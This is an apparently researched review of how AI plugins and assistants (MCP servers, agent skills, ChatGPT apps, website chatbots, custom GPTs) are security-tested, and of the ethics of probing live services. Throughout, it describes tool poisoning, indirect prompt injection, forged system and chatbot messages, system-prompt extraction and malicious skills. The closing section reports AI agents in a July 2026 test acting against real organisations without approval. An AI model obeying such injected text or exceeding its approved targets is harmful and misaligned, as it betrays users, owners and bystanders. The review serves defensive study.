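Finally, the tester needs to record exactly which client, model and settings were used. Huang and colleagues list the software version and model for each of the seven MCP assistants and clients they tested in November 2025. For one of them, the code editor Cursor, the model entry reads "Multiple models with default setting", which would be hard to reproduce now. The record needs to include the client as well as the model, since they report that the same model had different security outcomes in different clients. Settings can also matter. In MCPTox, attacks on the model Qwen3-8b succeeded 14.0% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on.

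For open-source software, the tester can record the exact revision of the code. Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, a packaged version of the benchmark, does this. For a commercial server, the best substitute is probably to save dated copies of the tool descriptions and the raw answers, and to repeat some of the first tests at the end to see whether anything has changed.

### An audit of one set of results

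Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much test results can depend on choices that papers rarely mention. They re-examined an evaluation of their own product, CASCADE, which inspects text before it reaches an MCP assistant. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, and they reviewed its decisions on 5,000 test texts one by one. The table shows how the results of a single run change with the counting rule and the choice of texts.

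| What counts as a detection | Texts included | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or referred | All 5,000 | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocked only | All 5,000 | 0.80% | 1.51% |
| Blocked or referred | 1,255 distinct texts without templates | 85.84% | 21.13% |

CASCADE blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts and referred 68.5% of them to a person, although the top row makes it look like a good detector with a tolerable number of false alarms.

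The result of a plugin test is ambiguous when the assistant asks the user to confirm an action. If the assistant proposes saving a hotel the attacker chose and waits for a yes, one tester might call that a successful attack and another a successful defence. They could publish opposite conclusions from identical runs, so it is better to report "acted", "asked" and "ignored" as separate results.

The bottom row differs because of where the texts came from. About two-thirds of the 5,000 texts had been placed inside one of five fixed templates that imitated tool calls, and nearly all of these texts were copies of others in the collection. Four templates contained only malicious texts and the fifth only harmless ones. A rule that read only the template caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, while a rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61.05%. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the harmless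 texts on their own, but only 3.2% of the same texts when they were put into the template. Anyone who expands a plugin test by pasting a few attack texts into templates could get similarly flattering results.

The audit also found that the result for a text could depend on when it was sent. CASCADE blocked some texts among the first 48 requests but only referred identical ones later, because its thresholds changed after a warm-up period. Running tests in random order, with some repeats, would help expose this kind of behaviour in a plugin or assistant. These findings come from one system, and the exact numbers may not carry over to others. The developers could also see all their own code and records, which a tester of a commercial plugin usually can't.

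### What MCPTox can say about a commercial product

MCPTox tests how models respond to poisoned tools, rather than the security of the 45 real MCP servers from which it takes 353 tools. For each of the 1,348 test cases, Wang, Gao and colleagues put a server's genuine tool list into the model's instructions and added a poisoned tool. They then gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tools it tried to call. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% to 72.8%.

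The vendors of those servers didn't write the poisoned descriptions, and the benchmark didn't test whether an attacker could get one into their products. The researchers set the delivery rate to 1 and measured how often the models obeyed. A high obedience rate for cases built around a particular server shows that models can misuse its legitimate tools when a hostile description appears alongside them, not that the server's code is flawed.

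The success criterion is also narrow, because the model must carry out the harmful action through one of the server's legitimate tools. If the model calls the poisoned tool instead, the run counts as a failure, and such runs made up 18.9% of failures. If that share held for every model, counting them as successes would raise the average success rate to about 48.5%. Runs with invalid output aren't counted.

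The rates also do not set a reliable upper or lower limit for a commercial assistant. MCPTox used a standard open-source MCP set-up, while a commercial assistant may add filters or ask for confirmation, which would tend to lower the rate. But MCPTox did not tune its attack texts to each model or to any defence, so a determined attacker might do better. The models it tested, such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. If a vendor's product used one of those models with a similar tool list, MCPTox would give a rough idea of its obedience rate, but the delivery rate has to come from tests on the product itself or on a faithful copy.

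## What can be tested without touching anyone else's live service?

Anyone can make a faithful copy of a plugin whose vendor publishes the code. Outsiders have less to examine when the vendor keeps the code on a private server, but researchers have still learned a good deal about plugins without sending hostile text to any vendor's live service. At a minimum, they can reason from the descriptions that a plugin has to publish. If the plugin comes as a set of files, they can read them and run them in isolation. They can also write their own plugins and run them on the real platform.

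### Predicting flaws from descriptions

Every MCP server has to describe its tools, because the model needs the descriptions to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC, a program that uses these descriptions to predict which tools would carry an outsider's instructions to the model. They call this "no-box" analysis because it works without reading the code, as in white-box testing, or using the system and observing its output, as in black-box testing.

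It works because a description rules out some designs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of HotCRP, whose documentation describes a feature for searching a database of submitted papers. Any implementation of that feature must let the user's search text influence a database query, so SQL injection is worth checking for. The documentation doesn't show whether the flaw exists, because that depends on the code.

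MCPSEC applies the same reasoning to indirect prompt injection. Suppose the imaginary travel plugin describes a tool that returns guest reviews for a hotel. Any working version of that tool must carry something from the reviews to the model. The description leaves out where the reviews come from and whether the server shortens or filters them. MCPSEC has a language model fill these gaps with guesses, including low-confidence ones. The guesses produce speculated data flows, which are possible paths from an outside source through the plugin to the model's context. Conventional code then assembles the paths and checks that each one connects. Zhang and colleagues chose to guess too much rather than too little because later evidence can rule out a wrong guess, but nobody will check a path that the program never proposed.

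The language model then grades each path on Zhang and colleagues' four preconditions for an attack:

| Axis | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | The source's wording arrives intact | The tool returns a summary or an extract |
| Attacker controllability | Anyone can write to the source, or anyone with an account (medium) | The attacker would need access to the user's own machine |
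| Semantic expressiveness | The output is free text | The output is an ID, a hash or one of a few fixed values |
| Sanitization | The server has no defence, or only a length limit (medium) | The server filters, escapes or removes suspicious text |

If a path looks dangerous, MCPSEC flags the tool and writes a short attack scenario. Zhang and colleagues call this a theory-of-concept, by analogy with a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of an attack. For the travel plugin, an outsider with a guest account might post a hotel review containing an instruction. When a user asks the assistant about that hotel, the tool returns the full review and the assistant follows the instruction. Nobody can run a theory-of-concept, but it lists the assumptions that someone with more access would need to check.

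The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server, so a platform could afford to run it on every plugin submitted for listing.

### What 94 out of 95 means

Zhang and colleagues ran MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers without giving it the code. MCPSEC flagged 143 of the tools.

Human evaluators then examined those 143 predictions with increasing amounts of evidence. From the descriptions alone, they judged 85.3% of the attack scenarios plausible. After reading the source code, they judged 73.4% plausible and another 2.1% partly so. Few of the failures were due to deliberate defences. More often, the server happened to reduce the outside content to an identifier, a count or a status code, or to reformat it in a way that lost the attacker's wording. Of the 143 tools, 132 had no filtering against hostile instructions. When the evaluators ran the tools with ordinary inputs,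 content that could have carried an instruction reached the output of 104 of them.

The researchers also confirmed 95 flaws by experiment among the 177 tools. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these. They compared it with a simpler agent that used the same model, GPT-5.4, and could revise its answers but did not reconstruct the data flows. The agent found 81. Of its 14 misses, 12 were in workplace services such as GitHub and Slack. It tended to treat an operation like merging a pull request (a proposed code change) as safe because the platform was trustworthy. MCPSEC examined the individual fields that the tool returned, including the pull request's title, which another user could have written.

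Finding 94 of 95 flaws is a recall of 98.9%, but a program can raise its recall by flagging more tools, at the risk of more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also ran MCPSEC with two other language models, and those results show the trade-off more clearly.

| Method | Tools flagged, of 177 | Confirmed flaws found, of 95 | Flagged tools without a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler agent, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 17 |
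| MCPSEC, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 49 |
| MCPSEC, Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 59 |
| MCPSEC, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 69 |
| Flagging everything | 177 | 95 | 82 |

MCPSEC flagged 143 tools and caught 94 of the 95 flaws. Picking 143 tools at random would catch about 77, so MCPSEC did clearly better than chance, but 94 is less impressive given how many tools it flagged. It raised 45 more flags than the simpler agent and found 13 more confirmed flaws. With DeepSeek's model, it found every confirmed flaw but flagged all except 13 tools.

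The last column does not count false alarms, because Zhang and colleagues never established that the other 82 tools were safe. Based on the known flaws, at least 66% of MCPSEC's flags were right. The source-code check suggests the true figure may be closer to three-quarters, although a tool can resist one attack scenario and still be vulnerable to another.

For someone choosing what to test, a missing flag is therefore more informative than a flag. Only one of the 34 unflagged tools had a confirmed flaw. Four-fifths of the sample was flagged, so a flag is a reason to look closer but little basis for telling a vendor that its product is vulnerable.

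MCPSEC may also do worse on private commercial servers than it did here, because GPT-5.4 may have been trained on the code of these popular open-source projects, even though MCPSEC was not given that code. The method can't detect a vendor who lies in a description, and because it considers one tool at a time, it misses attacks that pass through two plugins.

The method would be most useful for private servers. Of the 18,770 servers in Zhang and colleagues' registry count, 3,007 (16.0%) gave a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code. This only approximates the number of closed servers, because a vendor may publish its code without linking to it, and linked code may differ from what the server runs. Even getting the descriptions can take some effort, since 1,210 of the registered servers required a key or other secret before an assistant could connect.

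Sometimes an outsider can make a prediction but can't test it. MCPSEC predicted that a Slack tool for updating user groups could return a group description that an attacker had written earlier, and the source code supported this. But Slack offers user groups only in paid workspaces, and only members with the right role can manage them, so an independent analyst without that access couldn't have tested the prediction.

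### A marker outside and the attack text inside

To confirm the 95 flaws, Zhang and colleagues needed to show that hostile text could get through a tool, without leaving any where other people's assistants might read it. They split the test in two:

1. They planted a canary, a fixed and meaningless string, in a source under their own control, such as an issue or a message in an account they had created.
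2. They called the tool with ordinary parameters and checked whether the canary appeared in its output.
3. They ran a copy of the MCP server in a container on their own computer. When the canary came in from outside, they replaced it there with a real attack text.
4. They checked whether the text came out of the server in a form that could still work as an instruction.

They removed the planted canaries once they had saved the results. The hostile text never left their machine.

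The canary shows that an outsider can write to the source and that the tool fetches what the outsider wrote. The substitution shows that the server's own code doesn't remove the attack. Neither shows that a model would follow the attack's instructions, but Zhang and colleagues don't require that before they call a tool vulnerable. The procedure also has a small gap, because the attack text never passes through the outside service. If that service screened posts for hostile instructions, it might let the meaningless canary string through but stop a real attack, and the procedure would miss that defence.

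The first half does touch a live service, since someone else's computers store and return the canary. The researchers used their own accounts and harmless text, so the contact was slight. The second half needs server code that the tester can run, which a closed commercial plugin doesn't provide. For such a plugin, the canary can show that an outsider's text gets through, but not whether the vendor would have filtered out something more suspicious.

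In one case the researchers carried out a complete attack. Based on a tool's description, MCPSEC had flagged the tool, which lets an assistant run code in the Chrome browser. The researchers set up a web page, an assistant and the unmodified MCP server on their own systems, and put invented login data in the browser. When they asked the assistant to summarise the page, it followed an instruction hidden there and sent the login data to a collection point they controlled.

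### Plugins that arrive as files

Agent skills are easier to study because the user downloads the instructions and any scripts. Researchers can read all of it and run it in a sealed environment, and can do so for tens of thousands of skills.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, ran an automated scanner on 31,132 skills they had collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. It found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. The term covers malice, careless programming and patterns that are merely risky, such as a script that doesn't fix the version of a library it installs, and the scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Compared with labels assigned by hand, it had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%, so it was fairly good at finding what the researchers meant by a vulnerability. But it also flagged 67.4% of the skills made for security testing,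 some of which were presumably working as intended.

A related team drew on the same two marketplaces in January 2026 but counted only skills that it could show to be malicious. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned the text and code of 98,380 skills and flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file use. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 cases in which something suspicious happened and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380. A single actor was behind more than half of the 157.

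The two percentages differ by a factor of about 160, mostly because they measure different things. A skill was flagged if it contained a pattern that could do harm, but confirmed as malicious only if researchers saw it do something harmful in a way that looked deliberate. A skill that leaks a password through sloppy programming would count towards the 26.1% but not the 0.16%.

The count of 157 is also a minimum. Each run lasted no more than 60 seconds, and an attacker could wait longer. When Liu, Chen and colleagues re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they missed about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the time limit, so it is unclear whether those candidates are malicious. The marketplaces removed all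 157 skills after the researchers reported them, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. This is fairly weak evidence, since a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious.

The number of skills flagged also depends heavily on the scanner. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The paper then compared 2,887 of the flagged skills with the GitHub projects they belonged to. For example, a skill that reads server passwords looks alarming by itself, but less so inside a project for managing servers. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

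That figure may well be too low. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write project documentation that makes a malicious skill look normal. To save money, they also limited their automated review to short extracts from each project. By contrast, they report that one marketplace's own scanning marks 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, which is very likely much too high.

Even with skills, the files don't always contain everything that matters. Downloading and running code from elsewhere was the most common technique in the 157 malicious skills, and whoever controls that code can change it after a researcher has examined it. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. Although the original text was harmless, a stranger could have registered the old account name, recreated the project and served new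 content to anyone who installed the skill. To check this safely, the researchers registered the old account names themselves and entered the project names without creating the projects. They have kept the accounts so that nobody else can take them.

Researchers can inspect much less of a commercial plugin that runs on a vendor's server. They can read what the vendor sends to the user's side, but not the code that fetches hotel reviews and decides how much of them to pass on, which stays with the vendor.

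### Building both the attacker and the victim

How ChatGPT would treat a hostile plugin depends on OpenAI's software and models, so descriptions and files can't show it. Wang and colleagues tested this by writing two ChatGPT apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and an honest one that books hotels. They ran both in their own accounts and never published them. The hotel app had a single tool whose first input was a location, so the researchers could see at once whether an attack had changed the city.

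In the delayed version of the attack, the user asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo. The app returns a genuine list, but it also uses a documented function, meant for follow-up messages, to insert a false statement about the user's travel plans into the conversation. When the user later asks for hotels, ChatGPT has the legitimate hotel app search in Osaka. In the immediate version, the inserted text makes ChatGPT call the hotel app straight away, even though the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

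Wang and colleagues tried both versions on six models that ChatGPT offered in May 2026. Both worked on all six, though GPT 5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The researchers ran several separate conversations with each model but do not report success rates, so the experiment shows that all six models can be misled in this way, but not how often.

They also found that the follow-up function accepted two options missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gives an app's message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and the other hides the message from the user. They did this by reading the code that ChatGPT sends to every user's browser and by watching the traffic from their own apps. OpenAI ruled their report out of scope for its bug bounty.

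The researchers tried other routes into the conversation on one model, GPT 5.5 Thinking. Hostile text in a tool description influenced the model. The model also received hostile text through the structured data that a tool returns, but it resisted every variant they tried. This second result matters for honest vendors because a travel plugin could unknowingly return a hostile review in that data. The result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers made only a limited set of attempts on one model, and a determined attacker would try more.

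Wang and colleagues also examined how real apps used the follow-up function. They collected the public listings of all 888 apps then in the directory, and any interface code that ChatGPT would send to a user who connected the app. They found the function in 75 apps. The uses they checked by hand were harmless, such as asking the model to summarise a result, and none of the third-party code they could analyse used the two undocumented options. OpenAI could therefore remove those options without breaking those apps, but removing the whole function would disrupt dozens.

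The crawl collected only what any user receives. The researchers did not analyse any vendor's server, so they can't say which of the listed apps would pass on hostile text from outside. Some apps also build their follow-up messages from whatever their server sends at the time, and the interface code doesn't show what that will be.

They did not test OpenAI's review process either, since their malicious app never went through it. They argue that review would offer limited protection against a rug pull. That seems plausible, but proving it would have required submitting a malicious app to a public store, which Iqbal and colleagues had also decided against in 2023.

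### Seven assistants and four poisoned tools

Researchers can also test the same attack on different assistants. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues set up malicious MCP servers on their own computers and connected them to seven assistants and development tools. They made an innocent request, such as adding two numbers, and watched what happened. The four poisoned tools were designed to make the assistant read private files, log everything the user did with other tools, show a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script.

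| Assistant | Read private files | Log other tools | Disguised link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

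"Unsafe" means the attack succeeded without detection, and "partial" means it went ahead with warnings or limits. Cursor failed all four tests, while the other six assistants had one clear failure between them. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions before loading them.

A "safe" result doesn't always mean the assistant has a defence. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which could not display a disguised link. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the file-reading attack because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, so the result could change if the user switched models. In the last test, Cursor and Cline ran the script on the tester's explicit instruction, not a hidden one. The table also gives a single verdict for each combination, and the software is now more than a year old, so the results are better evidence that assistants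 differed widely than that any one of them is safe today.

### What these tests leave out

Researchers who write their own plugins can repeat an attack as often as they like without any risk to another vendor's customers, but they learn only about the platform. Wang and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could be led to send the wrong city to a hotel app. They had deliberately kept that app minimal, so their test couldn't show whether a real booking service would notice the mismatch or ask the customer to confirm the destination.

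These tests are also still subject to terms of service. No outside vendor's terms apply, but the ChatGPT experiments ran on OpenAI's systems, through OpenAI accounts, and sent its models text designed to mislead them. Huang and colleagues kept their malicious servers on local machines, but the assistants they tested relied largely on models hosted by companies such as Anthropic and Google. An institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research, approved their work, but such a board can't give permission on a platform's behalf.

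## What have tests of live commercial plugins found, and how were bystanders protected?

A few researchers have tested plugins that companies run and real customers use. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied plugins that add a chatbot to a shop's or a charity's website. Others have tested MCP servers and custom GPTs. All of them had to send messages to other people's systems, and their precautions varied widely.

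### Seventeen website chatbots

A website owner can add a chatbot by installing a plugin, writing a short system prompt (instructions for the model) and letting the plugin collect product information from the site. The plugin passes visitors' questions to a model from a company such as OpenAI. Some plugins contact the model from the website's own server, while others use the vendor's server, for which the owner pays the vendor a regular fee based on use.

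Kaya and colleagues chose 17 plugins. Seven came from a search of the WordPress plugin store that returned 116 results, and the other ten were mostly commercial products that work on any website. They dropped plugins that had few users or that they couldn't run in their set-up. They also dropped three commercial plugins, in use on about 300 websites, because the vendors offered neither a free tier nor a short subscription. They left out expensive business products such as Zendesk and Intercom from the start, so the results apply to the cheaper end of the market.

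The researchers did most of the security work on their own WordPress site, where they installed each plugin, added product pages from popular shops and watched the traffic between the browser and the plugin. This involved nobody else's website, although the ten generic plugins still sent the test messages through their vendors' servers.

The most serious flaw was in how eight of the plugins handled conversation history. A chatbot needs the earlier messages to answer the next one, and these plugins had the visitor's browser send them back each time without checking that they were genuine. A visitor could therefore rewrite the history and add a message that seemed to come from the chatbot. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also forge a system message, which the model would treat as coming from the site owner. Ranking messages by role protects a model only if the surrounding software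 labels them correctly, and these plugins let the attacker choose the label. None of them showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard.

About 8,000 websites used those eight plugins in August 2024, according to a public archive of web pages. When the researchers visited 200 websites that contained the code of one of the 17 plugins, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Based on the share of working chatbots for each plugin, somewhat more than 5,000 of the 8,000 websites probably had one.

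Fifteen of the 17 plugins could also collect text from the owner's website without separating the owner's words from those of customers, so a hostile product review could reach the model. Seven of those 15 plugins put the collected text in a system message, which gave customer reviews the same priority as the owner's instructions.

### Reviews that were already there

To find out whether real shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from P1, their name for the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

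The researchers used existing reviews to check whether such text reached the chatbots, so they didn't have to post anything. They asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several chatbots refused to discuss customers, so the 13% figure is probably too low. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The test also didn't measure how often these chatbots would obey a hostile review, because the researchers would have had to post one to find out on the live sites.

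### The probe of 300 websites

Kaya and colleagues exploited the forged-history flaw on live sites. They randomly chose 300 websites with P1 chatbots and tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Simply asking for it worked on 1% of them. Adding a forged system message that told the model to reveal its instructions worked on 56%, and adding a forged chatbot message worked on 55%. Overall, 219 of the chatbots (73%) revealed their instructions. These percentages imply that only about 38% did so under both kinds of forgery, so testing just one kind would have missed roughly a quarter of the sites that leaked.

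The researchers had no copy of the real instructions to compare with the answers, so they counted a leak if the answer had at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. A model could invent such sentences, but this is unlikely in most cases because 76% of the prompts they collected closely matched known templates.

The jump from 1% to 56% probably overstates the effect of forging a role, because the control lacked both the forged role and the attack's persuasive wording. Kaya and colleagues separated the two effects in the laboratory. They built a local copy of a water-bottle shop's chatbot and sent much the same hostile wording under each role, ten times per model. They used eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from 2024 and 2025, which are now several generations old.

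The table gives the results for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted extra system messages. Each percentage is the share of 50 runs in which the attack worked.

| Attack | Owner's instructions | Forged system message | Forged chatbot message | Ordinary visitor message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the instructions | Loose | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| | Strict | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Strict, coding forbidden | 60% | 32% | 0% |
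| Write computer code | Loose | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| | Strict | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Strict, coding forbidden | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Send a bad link to the owner's staff | Loose | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| | Strict | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| | Strict, coding forbidden | 60% | 36% | 2% |

Forging a role made a large difference even when the wording stayed nearly constant. An ordinary visitor almost never succeeded against these models, while a forged system message worked in between a quarter and nearly all of the runs. But a model often behaved the same way in all ten runs, so 60% can mean that three of the five models always failed. The last three rows therefore need some caution. Stricter instructions seem to make the chatbot more likely to misuse a tool, but most of the rise comes from two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

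In that attack, Google's models sent the link in every run after an ordinary visitor message, without any forgery. Fixing the history flaw would therefore have protected a shop using one of the OpenAI models much better than a shop using one of Google's.

The researchers also tested their local copy with a hostile review that told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results to the customer. When the plugin labelled the page text as tool output, the attack worked in about 6% to 13% of runs on average, depending on the owner's instructions. When the plugin added the text to the end of the system prompt, as several real plugins do, the attack worked in 32% to 41% of runs. With the text in the system prompt, the attack worked almost every time on some of the newer and larger models, perhaps because they were better at following whatever the system prompt contained.

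### Can a vendor's bounty speak for its customers?

Kaya and colleagues chose P1 for the live work because it was the most popular plugin, it suited automated testing, and its vendor ran a bug bounty that supported security research. They put contact details in every request and linked the sending address to a web page that described the project and explained how to opt out. They kept the collected data within the team and changed nothing on the sites except for adding entries to the plugin's logs.

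The researchers also avoided asking live chatbots about their tools, because a question might have triggered one and, for example, notified a shop's staff. Instead, they read the names of active tools in the code of P1's chat window, where the plugin exposed them. They found 144 chatbots with active tools, 42 of which had tools that the site's own developers had written. They left those custom tools out of their experiments because testing them would have required invasive probing.

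The paper mentions no consent from the owners of the 300 websites, so the justification for the tests depends largely on whether the vendor's bounty was sufficient permission. It arguably was, because the forged messages went to the vendor's servers and exploited a flaw in the vendor's code that only the vendor could fix. Site owners also benefited without having to do anything. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, and by December P1's vendor had fixed it by moving the conversation history to its own servers.

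But the instructions that the researchers extracted belonged to the site owners, and a vendor's invitation to test its software doesn't obviously cover text that someone else wrote and expected to keep private. Each test message also used up some of what the owner had paid for. The cost was probably trivial, but some owners run on tight limits. In the researchers' earlier check of 200 sites, 13 chatbots were down because they had run out of OpenAI credit. The sites' own customers also had something at stake, since Kaya and colleagues found chatbots that leaked email addresses and past exchanges with customer service.

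The opt-out was weaker than it sounds because P1's chat traffic goes to the vendor. The vendor would see the contact details in each request, but the shop owner probably wouldn't. An owner who did notice could object only after the first messages had arrived. Asking all 300 beforehand would have been slow and might have biased the sample toward security-minded owners, who might have been more likely to reply.

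The researchers had already proved with their own P1 account that the flaw existed, so they didn't need anyone else's website for that. The live probe added an estimate of how often the flaw could be exploited in practice and a collection of real instructions for modelling the laboratory tests. Most of those instructions were near-copies of templates, which the researchers could not have known in advance. The probe did little harm and produced useful results, but the bounty is best understood as the vendor's permission to test its own system. A vendor could extend that permission by stating in customer contracts that approved researchers may test customers' chatbots, or it could set up a few realistic chatbots for researchers to test.

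Reporting the flaw helped less with the other plugins. Four of the eight vendors replied within three days. One of them, whose plugin was on about 2,400 websites, said some customers relied on being able to modify messages, and it added only a warning in the logs. Most of the others took no action. The researchers also told two vendors about the danger from hostile reviews, and neither had acted by the time of the paper.

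### A scan of strangers' MCP servers

Padilla worked on a larger scale and had less contact with the owners. The July 2026 scan collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run from public sources such as plugin registries, code-sharing sites and search engines for internet-connected machines. Padilla confirmed 640 as working MCP servers by completing the protocol's opening exchange, then tested 414 of them with a program called Corvus. Corvus has 34 test modules: 13 examine what a server publishes about itself, and 21 send it requests. Padilla left out the tests that try to overload a server.

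Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the usual way for a user to grant an outside program limited access to an account. That figure overstates the problem, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the one run where Padilla counted servers that required no credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) let anybody call their tools. More alarmingly, 687 tools appeared to offer a way to run commands on the host machine without a login.

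Corvus also flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning and 22 for prompt injection. These counts are provisional, since the program relies on indirect signs and nobody has measured its error rate. Padilla checked only the 68 reported vulnerabilities by hand. The servers also may not closely resemble commercial plugins, since most belonged to individual developers, and 193 of the 464 that were online on 21 July had disappeared three days later.

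Padilla doesn't claim to have had the operators' consent. The paper appeals instead to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for internet research, and argues that the servers were open to the public, the tests collected no personal data, and the operators were told about each flaw at least 90 days before publication. Padilla also limited the number of simultaneous connections to avoid slowing anyone's service.

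Public access is a weak substitute for permission. Padilla treats a missing login as a security failing, which implies that many operators left their servers open by mistake, yet uses it to justify testing those servers. The paper also says the tests covered only servers that required no authentication, which seems inconsistent with its finding that 34 of the tested servers had OAuth.

Some tests went further than "proof of concept" suggests. To confirm SQL injection in a document-search server, Padilla sent a query that made the database return extra rows and compared the response's size with that of a normal one. Padilla neither read nor kept the contents, but the larger response means that the server did send them. Padilla also got a server to contact an internal address where cloud providers keep access credentials, and judged the result from the delay alone. Relying on timing was a good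 way to avoid seeing secrets, but the test still used a stranger's server to reach an address that was off limits to outsiders.

Corvus also sent test inputs to the tools that each server exposed. Padilla chose inputs meant to be harmless, but an outsider can't be sure what a tool will do when called. It might send an email or change a record. Kaya and colleagues declined to provoke live tools for that reason, and their rule seems better for anyone testing without the operator's agreement.

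Padilla reported all 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub, where 19 are now public and 49 remain confidential. Many developers had no security contact. When private reporting wasn't available, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository, which might alert attackers as well as the maintainer if the project is public.

### Custom GPTs

Two studies from 2025 sent hostile messages to custom GPTs. A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's systems and contacts its builder's server only if it has an action that does so. The main risk to the builder is therefore that private instructions and files will leak.

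*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) used an automated web browser to send the same seven messages to GPTs in OpenAI's store. One message asked the GPT to reveal its instructions. The others were meant to obtain forbidden or harmful material, such as directions for making an explosive, a fake email from a bank, and software that records what someone types.

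The paper reports a sample of 14,904 GPTs, but its results by category add up to only about 4,650. Even the smaller number would mean more than 32,000 hostile messages. About 93% of the GPTs revealed their instructions, and 91% wrote the bank email. The researchers conclude that over 95% lack adequate protection.

That conclusion mixes two problems. One is an attack on the builder, as when a user gets a GPT to reveal its instructions. The other is misuse, as when a GPT writes a fake bank email for the user who requested it, which breaks OpenAI's rules but doesn't turn the GPT against its user or builder. Six of the seven messages mainly tested whether the underlying model would refuse harmful requests, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about the security of plugins. Ogundoyin and colleagues include no statement on ethics or consent.

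Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the most popular GPTs in each category of the store. Their percentages imply a total of 96. A plain request got 80.2% of them to reveal their instructions. The researchers then tried twelve more elaborate methods on those that had refused, and the best method worked 84.2% of the time. Every GPT asked about its tools and files described them, including 40 tools that connected to outside services.

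They also tried to make the GPTs misuse three tools that OpenAI supplies: an image generator, a web browser and a program that runs code. A direct request worked in 40.5% of cases on average. The same request worked in 92.2% when the GPT read it in another application and in 95.4% when it read it in an uploaded file. Wu and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of three attempts worked, so all three rates are higher than the rate for a single attempt. The gap between them still suggests that the defences of the time screened the user's messages more closely than the text that the GPT fetched.

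This experiment exposed few bystanders. The researchers put the hostile text in their own code editor and in files they uploaded to their own chats, where no other user's assistant could come across it. They also limited the misuse tests to OpenAI's tools, so they did not deliberately attack any outside vendor's service.

Wu and colleagues were less considerate towards the GPTs' builders. To test possible defences, they used the leaked instructions to rebuild some of the GPTs, although they list unauthorised cloning among the harms that such leaks allow. They also name two products and give the number of private files in each, whereas Kaya and colleagues refer to plugins only by number. The ethics statement by Wu and colleagues says that the tests harmed neither the store nor other users, but it doesn't mention the builders.

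### When the tester is an AI agent

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance what their programs would send. A large plugin test can take thousands of runs, so researchers may want to use an AI agent that can adapt an attack as it goes, but the agent may also choose targets that nobody approved.

This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block malicious activity, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports.

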